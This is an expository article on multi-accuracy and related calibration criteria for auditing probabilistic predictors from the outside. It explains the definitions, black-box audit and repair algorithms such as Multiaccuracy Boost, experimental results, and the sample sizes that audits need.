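# Multi-accuracy as a criterion for auditing AI predictors from the outside

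## What does multi-accuracy ask of a predictor?

Multi-accuracy (most papers write "multiaccuracy") is a criterion for judging systems that assign probabilities to events, such as a borrower defaulting or a patient having a disease. A system meets the criterion when its errors are uncorrelated with every function on a list that the examiner fixed in advance. Most of these functions pick out a group of cases, such as women or applicants from rural districts. When they all do, the criterion requires the predictions to be right on average within each group. The idea comes from research on algorithmic fairness, with an older root in complexity theory, the study of what limited computation can achieve.

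Auditors have a practical reason to care about multi-accuracy. A bank that licenses a credit-scoring model, or a regulator who examines the bank, often cannot see the model's code or learned parameters, but can get a file that lists each case, the prediction for it and what later happened. They want to use this file to find out whether the system errs systematically, and a single accuracy figure is a poor guide. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) cites the Gender Shades study of three commercial face-recognition systems. All three were roughly 90% accurate at detecting gender on a popular benchmark, yet accuracy for dark-skinned women and light-skinned men differed by as much as 34 percentage points.

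### The condition

Let x stand for everything the auditor knows about a case. A predictor is a function f that gives each case a number f(x) between 0 and 1, which the user reads as the probability of some event. The outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The error is f(x) − y, with its sign kept, so a positive error means the prediction was too high.

An auditor can learn almost nothing from a single error. If the prediction for a borrower is 0.2, the error will be either 0.2 or −0.8, even if 0.2 is exactly the correct probability. Only averages over many cases are informative, so the auditor has to choose which averages to take.

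That choice is the job of the test functions. A test function c gives each case a number between −1 and 1, and the function class C is the set of all test functions in the audit. The auditor also picks a tolerance α, the largest average that still counts as a pass. The predictor is multi-accurate for C at tolerance α when

|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

Here E stands for the average over the audit distribution, the population from which the auditor draws cases.

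The simplest test function is the indicator of a group, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Multiplying the errors by it sets those of non-members to zero, so the average equals the group's share of the population times the mean error inside the group. The constant function 1 checks the mean error over the whole population. Test functions can also take a range of values. If an auditor rescales age to run from −1 to 1 and uses that as c, a large average reveals errors that rise or fall with age, without the need for age brackets.

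Published definitions differ, and some of the differences affect how to interpret a reported number. Kim and colleagues omit the absolute value and include the negative of each test function in the class, which is equivalent. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) averages the error within each group instead of over the whole population. With the population average, a tolerance of 0.02 allows a mean error of 0.2 in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases. The within-group average limits the mean error to 0.02 in each group, but the paper's algorithms then need a minimum group size.

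Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also compare predictions with the true rate p\*(x), the probability of the outcome given all the information in x. An auditor has only the outcomes y, but for multi-accuracy this makes no difference on average, because any function of x has the same average product with y as with p\*(x). The auditor can therefore use the recorded outcomes in place of the true rates, which nobody observes.

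### An example from lending

Suppose a lender's borrowers fall into four groups of equal size, and the lender's model predicts a 20% chance of default for every borrower.

| Group | Actual default rate | Prediction | Mean error in the group | Value of the group's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban men | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.025 |
| Rural men | 10% | 20% | +0.10 | +0.025 |
| Urban women | 10% | 20% | +0.10 | +0.025 |
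| Rural women | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.025 |

An auditor who tests men, women, urban borrowers and rural borrowers finds an average error of exactly zero in each group. Among men, the prediction is too low for the urban half and too high for the rural half, and the two errors cancel. Errors also cancel within each of the other three groups. The predictor therefore passes at any tolerance, however strict.

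If we add one more test function, the indicator of urban men, its value is a quarter of −0.10, or −0.025, so the predictor fails at α = 0.02. It would pass at α = 0.03, although urban men default 50% more often than the model predicts. A test that sets c to +1 for urban men and rural women and to −1 for the other two groups gives −0.10, because every group's error then counts with the same sign. Half of that value comes from the ±1 coding, since a 0-or-1 indicator for urban men and rural women gives −0.05. The same fault can therefore measure 0, 0.025 or 0.10, depending on the test function the auditor uses.

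More attributes make the problem worse. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the example. Suppose there are k yes-or-no attributes, every combination is equally common, and the event happens exactly when the number of yeses is odd. A predictor that always answers one half passes every single-attribute test with a value of zero, and it also passes every test for a combination of fewer than k attributes. With ten attributes, an auditor could check every group defined by nine or fewer of them and find no error. Yet every prediction is off by one half, and anyone who counted the yeses could have predicted each outcome perfectly.

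Kim and colleagues point out that if C contained every possible function, a predictor could pass only by matching the outcomes exactly, and nobody can learn to do that from a small sample. So a predictor is multi-accurate only for a particular class, and calling it multi-accurate means little without naming that class.

### Calibration and its relatives

Averages inside a group can also hide errors that have nothing to do with smaller groups. For example, half the members of a group might get a score of 0.1 and the other half a score of 0.9, while the true rate in both halves is 0.5. The mean prediction and the mean outcome are both 0.5, so the group's test gives zero and the predictor passes. But the scores are useless, and they mislead anyone who acts on them, because they sort people into low and high risk when the true rates are the same. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a more extreme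 version, with scores of 0 and 1, to argue that being right on average is too weak a protection against discrimination.

Calibration is the property this predictor lacks. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases with prediction v, a share v have the outcome, for every value v that it gives out. Of the people with a score of 0.1, one in ten should have the outcome. In the example it is one in two. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error,

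E|E[y | f(x)] − f(x)|,

which takes the gap between prediction and outcome rate at each predicted value and averages the sizes of these gaps over the population. If the group is the whole population, the gap is 0.4 at both scores, and so is the calibration error.

Calibration over the whole population says nothing about particular groups, so researchers have combined it with multi-accuracy at two different strengths. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in the class at once. In the form that Casacuberta and colleagues use, which covers graded test functions too, the condition is

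E|E[c(x)(y − f(x)) | f(x)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

Calibrated multi-accuracy requires multi-accuracy for C and calibration over the population as a whole. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a condition stronger than multi-accuracy but weaker than multicalibration.

A predictor can satisfy calibrated multi-accuracy exactly and still fail multicalibration, as an example with two equal-sized groups, A and B, shows. In each group, half the members score 0.3 and half score 0.7. In A, the true rate is 0.5 at both scores. In B, it is 0.1 among those who score 0.3 and 0.9 among those who score 0.7. Each group has a mean prediction of 0.5 and a mean outcome of 0.5, so the predictor is multi-accurate for A and B. It is also calibrated overall, because across both groups combined, the true rate is 0.3 among people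 who score 0.3 and 0.7 among those who score 0.7. It fails multicalibration because the scores carry no information about outcomes within A and are too close to 0.5 within B.

To check any of these conditions, an auditor multiplies the prediction errors by a test and averages the results. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, write the calibration error as the largest average of h(f(x))(y − f(x)), where h can be any function that turns a predicted value into +1 or −1. The test for calibration therefore depends on the prediction instead of on the case. For multicalibration, the auditor uses products of the two kinds of test, c(x)h(f(x)). An auditor can compute all of these averages from the same file of cases, predictions and outcomes.

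The stronger notions do not make up for a poor function class. The lender's flat 20% prediction is calibrated overall and among men, women, urban borrowers and rural borrowers, because the default rate is 20% overall and in each of those groups. It therefore satisfies multicalibration for the four single-attribute groups, but it is still wrong for urban men.

### The geometry of the error

We can picture which errors an audit with a given class C can detect by treating functions of x as vectors, with the average of the product of two functions as their inner product. Two functions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when that average is zero. A predictor is multi-accurate at tolerance zero when its mean error f(x) − p\*(x) is orthogonal to every test function in C.

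The difference between the predictor and the true rate is then orthogonal to every weighted sum of test functions too. As Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) state in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, the predictor and the true rate therefore have the same projection onto the space that the test functions span. Multi-accuracy does not limit how far apart they are outside that space.

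In the lending example, a function that depends only on a borrower's group is a list of four numbers, so these functions form a four-dimensional space. The indicators of men, women, urban and rural borrowers span only three of the dimensions, because the indicators of men and women add up to the constant function 1, and so do those of urban and rural borrowers. The auditor therefore left out one direction, the function that is +1 for urban men and rural women and −1 for the others. The model's mean error is exactly −0.1 times this function.

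With a tolerance above zero, multi-accuracy requires only near-orthogonality. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) explains this condition without geometry. Roughly, no test in the class can distinguish cases where the prediction is too high from cases where it is too low. The paper stresses that such a predictor may still make many mistakes, but they follow no pattern that the tests can detect.

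### Why it is not a parity rule

Multi-accuracy compares each group's predictions with that group's own outcomes, whereas many well-known fairness criteria compare groups with each other. Statistical parity requires the same average prediction, or the same rate of favourable decisions, in each group. Other criteria require equal false positive rates, or balance, which means that people with the same outcome get the same average prediction whichever group they belong to.

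The lender's model shows how much the two approaches can differ. It predicts 20% for everyone, which satisfies both statistical parity and balance but is wrong by ten percentage points for every borrower group in the table. Predicting the true rates instead would make it multi-accurate for every class one could choose, but it would no longer satisfy parity between urban and rural men, who would get different predictions.

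Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same point with a weather example. A year ahead, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten winter days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts could hardly be better, but they violate balance because the dry days in A had a forecast of 80% and the dry days in B had one of 20%. Nobody could have known beforehand which days would stay dry, so equalising the forecasts would have made them worse. Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic test that lowered its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to match everyone else's would serve them badly.

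There is a case for parity rules when the outcomes themselves reflect an injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that members of a group may earn less because of past discrimination, and that preferential treatment may then be appropriate. Multi-accuracy cannot help with this because it measures predictions against recorded outcomes, so a predictor that reproduces an unjust pattern will pass. But to find out whether a system errs, an auditor has to compare its predictions with what happened. Parity rules either leave out that comparison or use outcomes only to sort people before comparing groups.

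Both approaches, however, have trouble with overlapping groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied this problem for statistical parity and false positives in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. A classifier can look fair on each group in a fixed list yet treat people very unequally where the groups intersect. This can happen without a contrived example or a malicious designer. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments published in 2019 found that common fairness algorithms often met their targets on single attributes while substantially violating them for intersections.

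### Where the idea comes from

The condition predates the name "multi-accuracy". In a 2009 paper unrelated to fairness or auditing, Trevisan and colleagues proved that for any function g with values between 0 and 1, however complicated, there is a comparatively simple function h that no member of a chosen family F can distinguish from g, meaning that |E[g(x)c(x)] − E[h(x)c(x)]| ≤ ε for every c in F. If g is the true rate and h is the predictor, this is multi-accuracy with tolerance ε. They wanted the theorem for its consequences elsewhere in mathematics, including a result on approximating large graphs and another on problems that are hard to solve even on typical inputs.

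Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced the condition to fairness research in a paper that first circulated in 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2018. They called it "multi-accurate in expectation" and treated it mainly as a preliminary to multicalibration, the paper's focus. They credited the algorithm for achieving multi-accuracy to the 2009 paper.

In work released in 2018 and published in 2019, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou studied the weaker condition in its own right and made it a tool for outside auditors. They assume that the auditor has black-box access, meaning access to the predictor's outputs but not its internals, and a fairly small set of cases with known outcomes. They assume nothing about how the predictor was built, and they explicitly allow for one designed to fail a particular group while looking accurate overall.

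## How is a system audited from the outside?

The simplest audit takes a list of groups, computes the average error for each one and compares it with the tolerance. The list can be too long to write by hand, because twenty yes-or-no attributes give 77,520 groups that combine four attributes. Kim and colleagues therefore use a learning algorithm to look for a pattern in the errors. The auditor then checks whether the pattern holds on new cases.

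1. Draw cases with known outcomes from the audit distribution and split them at random into two parts.
2. Record the system's prediction f(x) for every case.
3. Subtract the outcome from the prediction to get the error, f(x) − y.
4. On the first part, train a simple model to predict the error from x. Call the trained model h, and scale it so that its values lie between −1 and 1.
5. On the second part, compute the average of h(x)(f(x) − y). If it exceeds α, the system fails, and h is the witness.

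Black-box access is enough for all five steps. For step 4, Kim and colleagues used ridge regression and small decision trees. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and a decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

### Why the auditor needs fresh data

A flexible learning algorithm can find patterns in pure noise. Suppose every borrower has a 20% risk of default and a lender's model correctly predicts 0.2 for each. The error f(x) − y is 0.2 for a borrower who repays and −0.8 for one who defaults. An algorithm that memorises the sample can return h(x) = f(x) − y for each borrower in it. The average of h(x)(f(x) − y) over that sample is then the mean squared error, 0.16, so a flawless model fails the audit at any reasonable tolerance. On new borrowers, h is unrelated to who defaults, and the average is close to zero.

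Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a dispute in which an auditor points to a group that did better than the system predicted. The learning algorithm may have done too little to identify the group's potential, or the members may simply have been lucky. Fresh data can settle the matter, because luck does not carry over to new members of the group.

An auditor who changes the search after seeing its result on the second part of the sample is in effect training on that part. Anyone who audits repeatedly therefore needs to use a new sample each time or add noise to the computed averages so that the search cannot adapt too closely to one sample.

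### What a witness reveals

The witness assigns each case x a score h(x). Predictions tend to be too high where h(x) is strongly positive and too low where it is strongly negative. An auditor can sort the cases by the size of their scores and examine those at the top.

Kim and colleagues tried this with a classifier that detects gender from photographs. Their test images came from PPB, a set of faces from the Gender Shades study balanced by gender and skin colour. In the first round, the three images with the largest scores all showed women, both black and white, and those with the smallest scores all showed men in suits. After one round of repair, the top images all showed dark-skinned women. The auditing algorithm had no labels for race or skin colour, so such an audit can expose a group that the classifier serves badly even when nobody has labelled that group in the data.

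A witness shows where the errors are but not what causes them. Kim and colleagues suspected that the classifier treated suits as a sign that the person was a man. That is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

### Two meanings of "pass"

A predictor f passes an audit by algorithm A when the function h that A returns satisfies E[h(x)(f(x) − y)] ≤ α. It is (C, α)-multi-accurate when the inequality holds with every function c in the class C in place of h. A predictor can therefore pass the audit without being multi-accurate if A misses a violation in C.

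Suppose the lender who predicts 20% for everyone is audited with C, the set of decision trees of depth at most two. One of these trees splits borrowers by sex and then by location, which separates urban men and rural women, whose risk the model underestimates, from the other borrowers, whose risk it overestimates. Its value is 0.10. But many algorithms grow a tree one split at a time, choosing each split for its immediate benefit. Neither sex nor location alone helps to predict the errors, so an algorithm that stops when no single split helps will return nothing. The model then passes an audit by that algorithm, although it is far from multi-accurate for C.

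If A is guaranteed to find a violation whenever C contains one, up to a small slack, then a predictor that passes A's audit is multi-accurate for C. Learning theorists call such an algorithm an agnostic learner for C, and Kim and colleagues assume one when they calculate how much data the procedure needs. Ridge regression comes close for linear functions because it solves for the best weights directly, but growing a tree one question at a time doesn't guarantee that a violation will be found. For rich classes, a complete search may take too much computing time.

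A failed audit is easier to interpret than a passed one. If h correlates with the predictor's errors on fresh data by more than chance can explain, the fault is real, whichever algorithm produced h.

### Turning a witness into a repair

An auditor can also use the witness to correct the predictions, by lowering them where h is positive and raising them where it is negative. Multiaccuracy Boost, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues designed, does this in a loop:

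1. Split the cases by the system's original prediction, into those at or below one half and those above.
2. With fresh data, audit the current predictions on all cases, on the low part and on the high part. Keep the witness with the largest average.
3. If that average is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the cases on which that witness was found and multiply the odds of each prediction, f(x)/(1 − f(x)), by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a step size. Return to step 2.

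The split helps because a classifier's false alarms and misses may have different causes, and each cause may be easier to find separately.

In the lending example, a prediction of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. Suppose the witness is −1 for urban men and rural women and +1 for everyone else, and the step size is 0.5. One update raises the predictions for urban men and rural women to 0.29, close to their true rate of 0.30, and lowers the others to 0.13, closer to their true rate of 0.10. The value of the test drops from 0.10 to 0.02.

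The repaired system is the original system plus a list of corrections. For a new case, the user runs the original system and then applies the corrections in order, as the implementation in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) does.

Kim and colleagues prove that the loop ends by tracking the log loss, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened. Each update lowers the average loss by at least

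η E[h(x)(f(x) − y)] − η².

The audit measures the average in this formula, so a large violation guarantees a large improvement. With η = α/4 and some allowance for sampling error, the loss falls by at least α²/16 per round. Because the loss cannot go below zero, the number of rounds is at most 16 times the starting loss divided by α². A predictor that always answers one half has a loss of 0.69, so with a tolerance of α = 0.1 the limit is about 1,100 rounds. The experiments took between 5 and 50. For the face images, Kim and colleagues used a faster variant that fits the slope of the loss instead of the raw error. Under favourable conditions, its number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

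They also prove what they call a "do-no-harm" bound. It concerns the classification error, which is the share of cases where rounding the prediction to 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population, and suppose the algorithm audits the indicator of S and its negative. If α ≤ βγ, then

error in S after repair ≤ 3 × (error in S before repair) + 4β.

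Among the members of S to whom the original system gave predictions above one half, the audit keeps the average prediction from falling far below the average outcome. Each positive case that the repaired system newly misses adds a shortfall of at least one half, and only the original false alarms can offset it. The rate of new misses is therefore at most twice the original error rate plus a term in β. The original false alarms may also remain, which raises the factor from 2 to 3. The same argument covers the members at or below one half.

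### The first experiments

In their main test of the method, Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to detect gender using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 face images. The network reached 98.4% accuracy on CelebA. They then audited and repaired it with two other image sets. LFW+a is demographically similar to CelebA, and its test portion had 6,880 images. PPB is demographically balanced but much smaller, with 855 images for the audit and 415 for the test. The auditing algorithm used a compressed representation of each image, and the choice of representation had a modest effect on the results.

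The income task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The original network learned from 27,145 people, and the audit used another 3,017. For the disease task, Kim and colleagues took real data on 40,000 people from the UK Biobank but simulated the disease outcomes, using a different formula for each combination of age group and gender. The network learned from 32,000 of them, and the audit used 4,000. In both tasks, neither the network nor the auditing algorithm received the attributes that defined the groups.

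The table gives classification errors, including those of an alternative method that used the same audit data. For faces, the alternative was to retrain the last two layers of the network, which requires access to its internals. For income and disease, the alternative was to train a separate network for each group.

| Task | Group | Original | Repaired | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, LFW+a | Women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
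| Faces, LFW+a | Men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Faces, PPB | Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Faces, PPB | Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Income | Everyone | 19.3% | 14.7% | 19.7% |
| Disease | Older women | 36.8% | 26.5% | 37.6% |
| Disease | Everyone | 18.9% | 16.0% | 19.5% |

On the income and disease tasks, error fell in every group that Kim and colleagues report, and the repair outperformed the separate networks. On the face task, retraining did better overall, but the repair did better when audit data was very scarce.

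After the repair, the error for men rose on both sets of faces. On PPB, there were about four mistakes among 230 men instead of one, too few to mean much. On LFW+a, there were roughly 135 more mistakes about men and 170 fewer about women. Kim and colleagues report that the overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but their separate figures for women and men average to 4.9%.

The task itself probably explains part of this. A system that detects gender can mistake women for men or men for women, so a correction that pushes doubtful faces towards "woman" will label more women correctly but mislabel some men.

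The do-no-harm bound does not rule out the increase in error for men, who made up 79% of LFW+a. Their error rose from 0.7% to 3.2% in the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, who call the bound very pessimistic and had expected no increase. At a tolerance of 0.02, the bound would allow an error of about 12%. Guaranteeing an error no higher than 3.2% would require a tolerance of about 0.002, which would make the limit on the number of rounds almost a hundred times higher. The bound also covers only groups whose indicators the algorithm audits, and it is not clear that an algorithm working from compressed images audits the indicator for men. Anyone who repairs a system this way should measure the error of the well-served groups afterwards rather than rely on the bound.

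### Does the repair help in practice?

Kim and colleagues concede that they may have achieved some of their gains because the original models were poorly trained. Later studies have examined this possibility, mostly with repairs for multicalibration, which work in much the same way but also correct errors separately within each range of predicted values.

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer with a fixed amount of data should divide it between training and repair. They ran two kinds of repair algorithm, including the original one by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models for tabular data. Their main measure was the highest calibration error among 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset.

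Small neural networks gained little on tabular data. In a medical expenditure survey, the original algorithm raised the network's worst-group error from 0.086 to 0.104 and cut its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%. Mortgage data was an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07, but the setting with the lowest worst-group error reduced accuracy by about 2%. Models that started out poorly calibrated benefited much more. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier known for overconfident scores, the worst-group error in the medical survey fell from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, which adjusts all scores with a single non-decreasing function and ignores groups, reduced it to 0.122 without tuning.

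The results were better for images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For one model that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six, and it did better than the original algorithm for a model that detects toxic comments.

Well-trained models have little to gain from repair because a violation means that training left an improvement unused. If a test function c reveals an average error of v, subtracting the right multiple of c from the predictions lowers the mean squared error by v²/E[c(x)²]. In the lending example, v is 0.10 and c is always +1 or −1, so the improvement is 0.01. A model that has exhausted such improvements has nothing to repair. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves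 a result of this kind for networks under idealised training. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) supports the converse, since models that had learned from incomplete or indirect labels started with larger violations and repair was especially useful for them.

Unlike the developer Hansen and colleagues had in mind, an outside auditor cannot retrain the system, so using data for a repair takes none away from training. The repair should therefore be compared with other corrections that need only the system's outputs, such as isotonic regression.

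Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, repaired models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Across groups that combined race or ethnicity with gender, the mean calibration error fell from 0.083 to 0.065 at one Boston hospital and from 0.111 to 0.080 at another. The repaired models ranked patients by risk about as well as before. These gains are useful, but the study did not compare the repair with isotonic regression, which might have achieved some of them too.

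In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues at Meta (2025) report results that they say contradict Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive and that developers may have to give up accuracy to achieve multicalibration. The paper presents a repair algorithm that needs no list of groups. In each round, the algorithm trains an ensemble of decision trees on the features of each case and the previous round's prediction. It stops when the loss on held-out cases no longer falls.

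Their benchmark results support this only in part. Averaged over 11 tabular datasets and a very large collection of groups, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The older algorithm did no better than Hansen and colleagues would have predicted, although on a short list of predefined groups it reduced the error by 36%, compared with 16% for isotonic regression. All the methods started from logistic regression, a simple model that misses many patterns that decision trees can pick up. Tax and colleagues did not test whether a stronger model trained on the same data would have needed correction. On the two smallest datasets, which Hansen and colleagues had also used, MCGrad's gains were only 3% and 4%.

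The evidence from Meta's products is stronger, because many of the models there were already ensembles of decision trees. MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that ignores groups, on 24 of the 27 models in live tests. On another platform, it improved the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models. These results show that a repair can improve calibration and accuracy together, even for capable models. Tax and colleagues did not include isotonic regression in the product tests, so the results do not show how it would have compared.

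*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that this style of repair ends in a multi-accurate predictor if each round can add any multiple of any test function to the current prediction. For multicalibration, each round must also be able to limit the change to a range of predicted values. The paper does not show that the method needs less data than older ones.

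MCGrad's stopping rule is meant to prevent harm by returning the original predictions if the first round does not help. Even so, in the worst-affected tenth of the 120 models, a standard measure of how well the scores identify positive cases fell by 2% or more. In a later sample of 65 models, the corresponding figure was almost 5%. Tax and colleagues investigated some of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test cases from different populations.

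## How much labelled data does an audit need?

An auditor has to estimate the true average of c(x)(f(x) − y) from the cases in the file. With a few hundred cases, the estimate can easily be off by more than the tolerance, so a pass or a violation may be due to chance. The number of cases needed depends mostly on the precision the auditor wants, and much less on the number of tests.

### A finite list of tests

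Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that an average over n independent cases lands far from its true value. It uses only the range of the quantity. Since c(x)(f(x) − y) always lies between −1 and 1, the inequality gives, for a single test,

P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−nt²/2).

With |C| tests, the chance that at least one sample average is off by t or more is at most the sum of the individual chances, 2|C|e^(−nt²/2). Statisticians call this step a union bound. Requiring the sum to be at most δ and solving for n gives

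n ≥ 2 ln(2|C|/δ)/t².

With this many cases, every average in the audit is within t of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

For t = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, one test needs about 18,000 cases, 1,000 tests need about 53,000, and a million tests need about 88,000. The requirement grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of tests. Increasing precision by halving t to 0.01 quadruples the requirement, to about 212,000 cases for 1,000 tests.

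The precision t also has to be finer than the tolerance α. Suppose α is 0.04 and t is 0.02. If every sample average is at most 0.02 in absolute value, the auditor can conclude that the predictor is multi-accurate at 0.04. If any exceeds 0.06 in absolute value, the auditor can conclude that it isn't. If the largest absolute value is between these two thresholds, the auditor needs more data. If t were equal to α, the predictor could pass only if every sample average were exactly zero.

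Proving that a predictor fails takes less data than proving that it passes. Once the auditor has found a witness on the first part of the sample, they evaluate only that function on the second part, so 18,000 fresh cases give a precision of 0.02 however large the class is. A pass is a claim about every function in the class, so the auditor needs enough data to test them all.

Calibration only adds tests to the list, one for each way of assigning +1 or −1 to the scores a system gives out. With 20 different scores, that is 2^20 tests, or about a million. An audit of calibrated multi-accuracy with 1,000 test functions therefore needs about 88,000 cases. Multicalibration pairs each of the 1,000 functions with each of the million assignments. This makes a billion tests, but the number of cases needed rises only to about 122,000.

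### Infinite classes

The formula gives no answer if C is infinite, for example when the auditor wants to check everyone above age a for every possible a. But an age threshold can split a sample of n people in at most n + 1 ways, so most of these tests are indistinguishable on the sample.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, generalizes this idea. It is the largest number of cases that the groups in the class can split in every possible way. Age thresholds have dimension 1, because no group of the form "older than a" contains the younger of two people without the older. Age intervals have dimension 2. A class of dimension d can split n cases in at most (en/d)^d ways, so a term of about d ln n replaces ln|C|. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that, up to logarithmic factors, a multi-accuracy audit with precision t needs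 at most a constant times d/t² cases. The proof does not specify the constant, so an auditor can use the result to see how the requirement grows with d and 1/t, but not to set a sample size.

Okoroafor also shows that some dependence on d is unavoidable, because for some classes no method can estimate the error to within ε from fewer than √d/(90ε²) cases. In the hard example, there are d kinds of people and the predictor gives everyone the same probability. Either that probability is right for every kind, or the true rate is slightly higher for half of the kinds and slightly lower for the other half. The auditor does not know which kinds are in which half, and the overall rate is the same either way, so the auditor gains evidence only when several people of the same kind appear in the sample. The result is stated for multicalibration, which is the same condition as multi-accuracy when the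 predictor is constant. The two results leave a gap between √d and d.

If the test functions take a range of values, the auditor can use a cover, which is a finite list of functions such that each function in C has a neighbour on the list that differs from it by at most a small amount η in every case. Replacing a function by its neighbour changes both the true average and the sample average by at most η, so the auditor can apply the finite formula to the list and add 2η to the error. The logarithm of the length of the shortest such list is the metric entropy of the class. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, show that metric entropy largely determines how much data it takes to learn a predictor that withstands a class of tests, if the learner knows the distribution of cases. If the learner doesn't know the distribution,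 the amount of data depends largely on the fat-shattering dimension instead, a version of the VC dimension for functions that take a range of values.

Some infinite classes of test functions need no extra data. One example is the class of all weighted sums of the 1,000 test functions, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The value of such a sum is the same weighted sum of the individual values, so in absolute value it cannot exceed the largest of them. The 53,000 cases that suffice for the list therefore also suffice for the whole class.

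### Small groups

A group's test averages over the whole population, so a tolerance of α limits the group's mean error only to α/γ, where γ is the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a tolerance of 0.02 does not limit its mean error. The predictor would pass even if it gave every member a probability of zero and every member had the outcome.

The auditor can choose a stricter tolerance. To estimate the mean error in a 1% group to within 0.05, the test needs a precision of 0.0005, and for 1,000 such groups Hoeffding's inequality then gives a sample size of 85 million cases. This is far more than needed, because the inequality allows for values spread over the whole range from −1 to 1, whereas c(x)(f(x) − y) is zero for the 99% of cases outside the group.

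Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² into account. When no value is more than about 1 away from the mean, it is enough to have

n ≥ (2σ² + 2t/3) ln(2|C|/δ)/t².

Suppose 20% of the group's members have the outcome and the system predicts 0.2 for each. The squared error averages 0.16 inside the group, so the variance of the product over the population is about 0.0016. The audit then needs about 150,000 cases instead of 85 million, including 1,500 from the group. The reduction is smaller for tests that involve everyone. With the same outcome rate, 1,000 tests at a precision of 0.02 need about 8,800 cases instead of 53,000. Auditors do not know the variance beforehand, but they can estimate it from the same file with a modest number of extra cases.

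An audit needs the 1,500 group members whichever inequality the auditor uses. If one person in 10,000 belonged to the group, a random sample would have to contain 15 million cases to include that many. An auditor who can identify members in advance should sample them separately.

Researchers usually design error measures to give small groups less weight. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, multiply each group's error by its share of the population, because an extremely rare group could otherwise determine the result without ever appearing in the sample. Okati, Haimovich and colleagues, in *Measuring Multi-Calibration*, weight groups by their signal-to-noise ratio and find that the measure becomes noisy without these weights. Weighting makes the overall figure more stable but less informative about small groups. Anyone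 concerned about a particular small group needs that group's mean error, with a margin of uncertainty.

### Many groups at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, compute such margins for many groups together. They work with any bounded measure of performance, so an auditor interested in multi-accuracy can use the error f(x) − y and check how far its mean in each group is from zero. Their method uses the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty of a result by resampling the data:

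1. Compute the mean error of every group in the file of n cases.
2. Draw n cases from the file with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and compute the means again.
3. For each group, take the change in the mean and scale it according to the group's size. Record the largest scaled change over all groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below determines the margin for every group.

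In large samples, the bootstrap margins hold for all groups simultaneously with 95% probability. They can be tighter than margins from a union bound, which adds up the error probabilities of the individual tests. Groups that share most of their members tend to have similar sampling errors, and the resampled files reflect this. The theory also covers infinite collections of groups with finite VC dimension.

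The scaling in step 3 matters because the means of tiny groups vary so much that they would otherwise dominate the maximum. The simplest remedy multiplies each change by roughly the square of the group's share. This keeps the margins valid but makes them uselessly wide for all but the largest groups. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, margins shrink with the square root of the number of members, as they would for a single group, for groups above a size that the auditor sets (they used 1% of the population). Margins widen quickly for groups below that size, but the method does not exclude any group. To check multicalibration, Cherian and Candès treat the members of a group who received the same score as a separate group.

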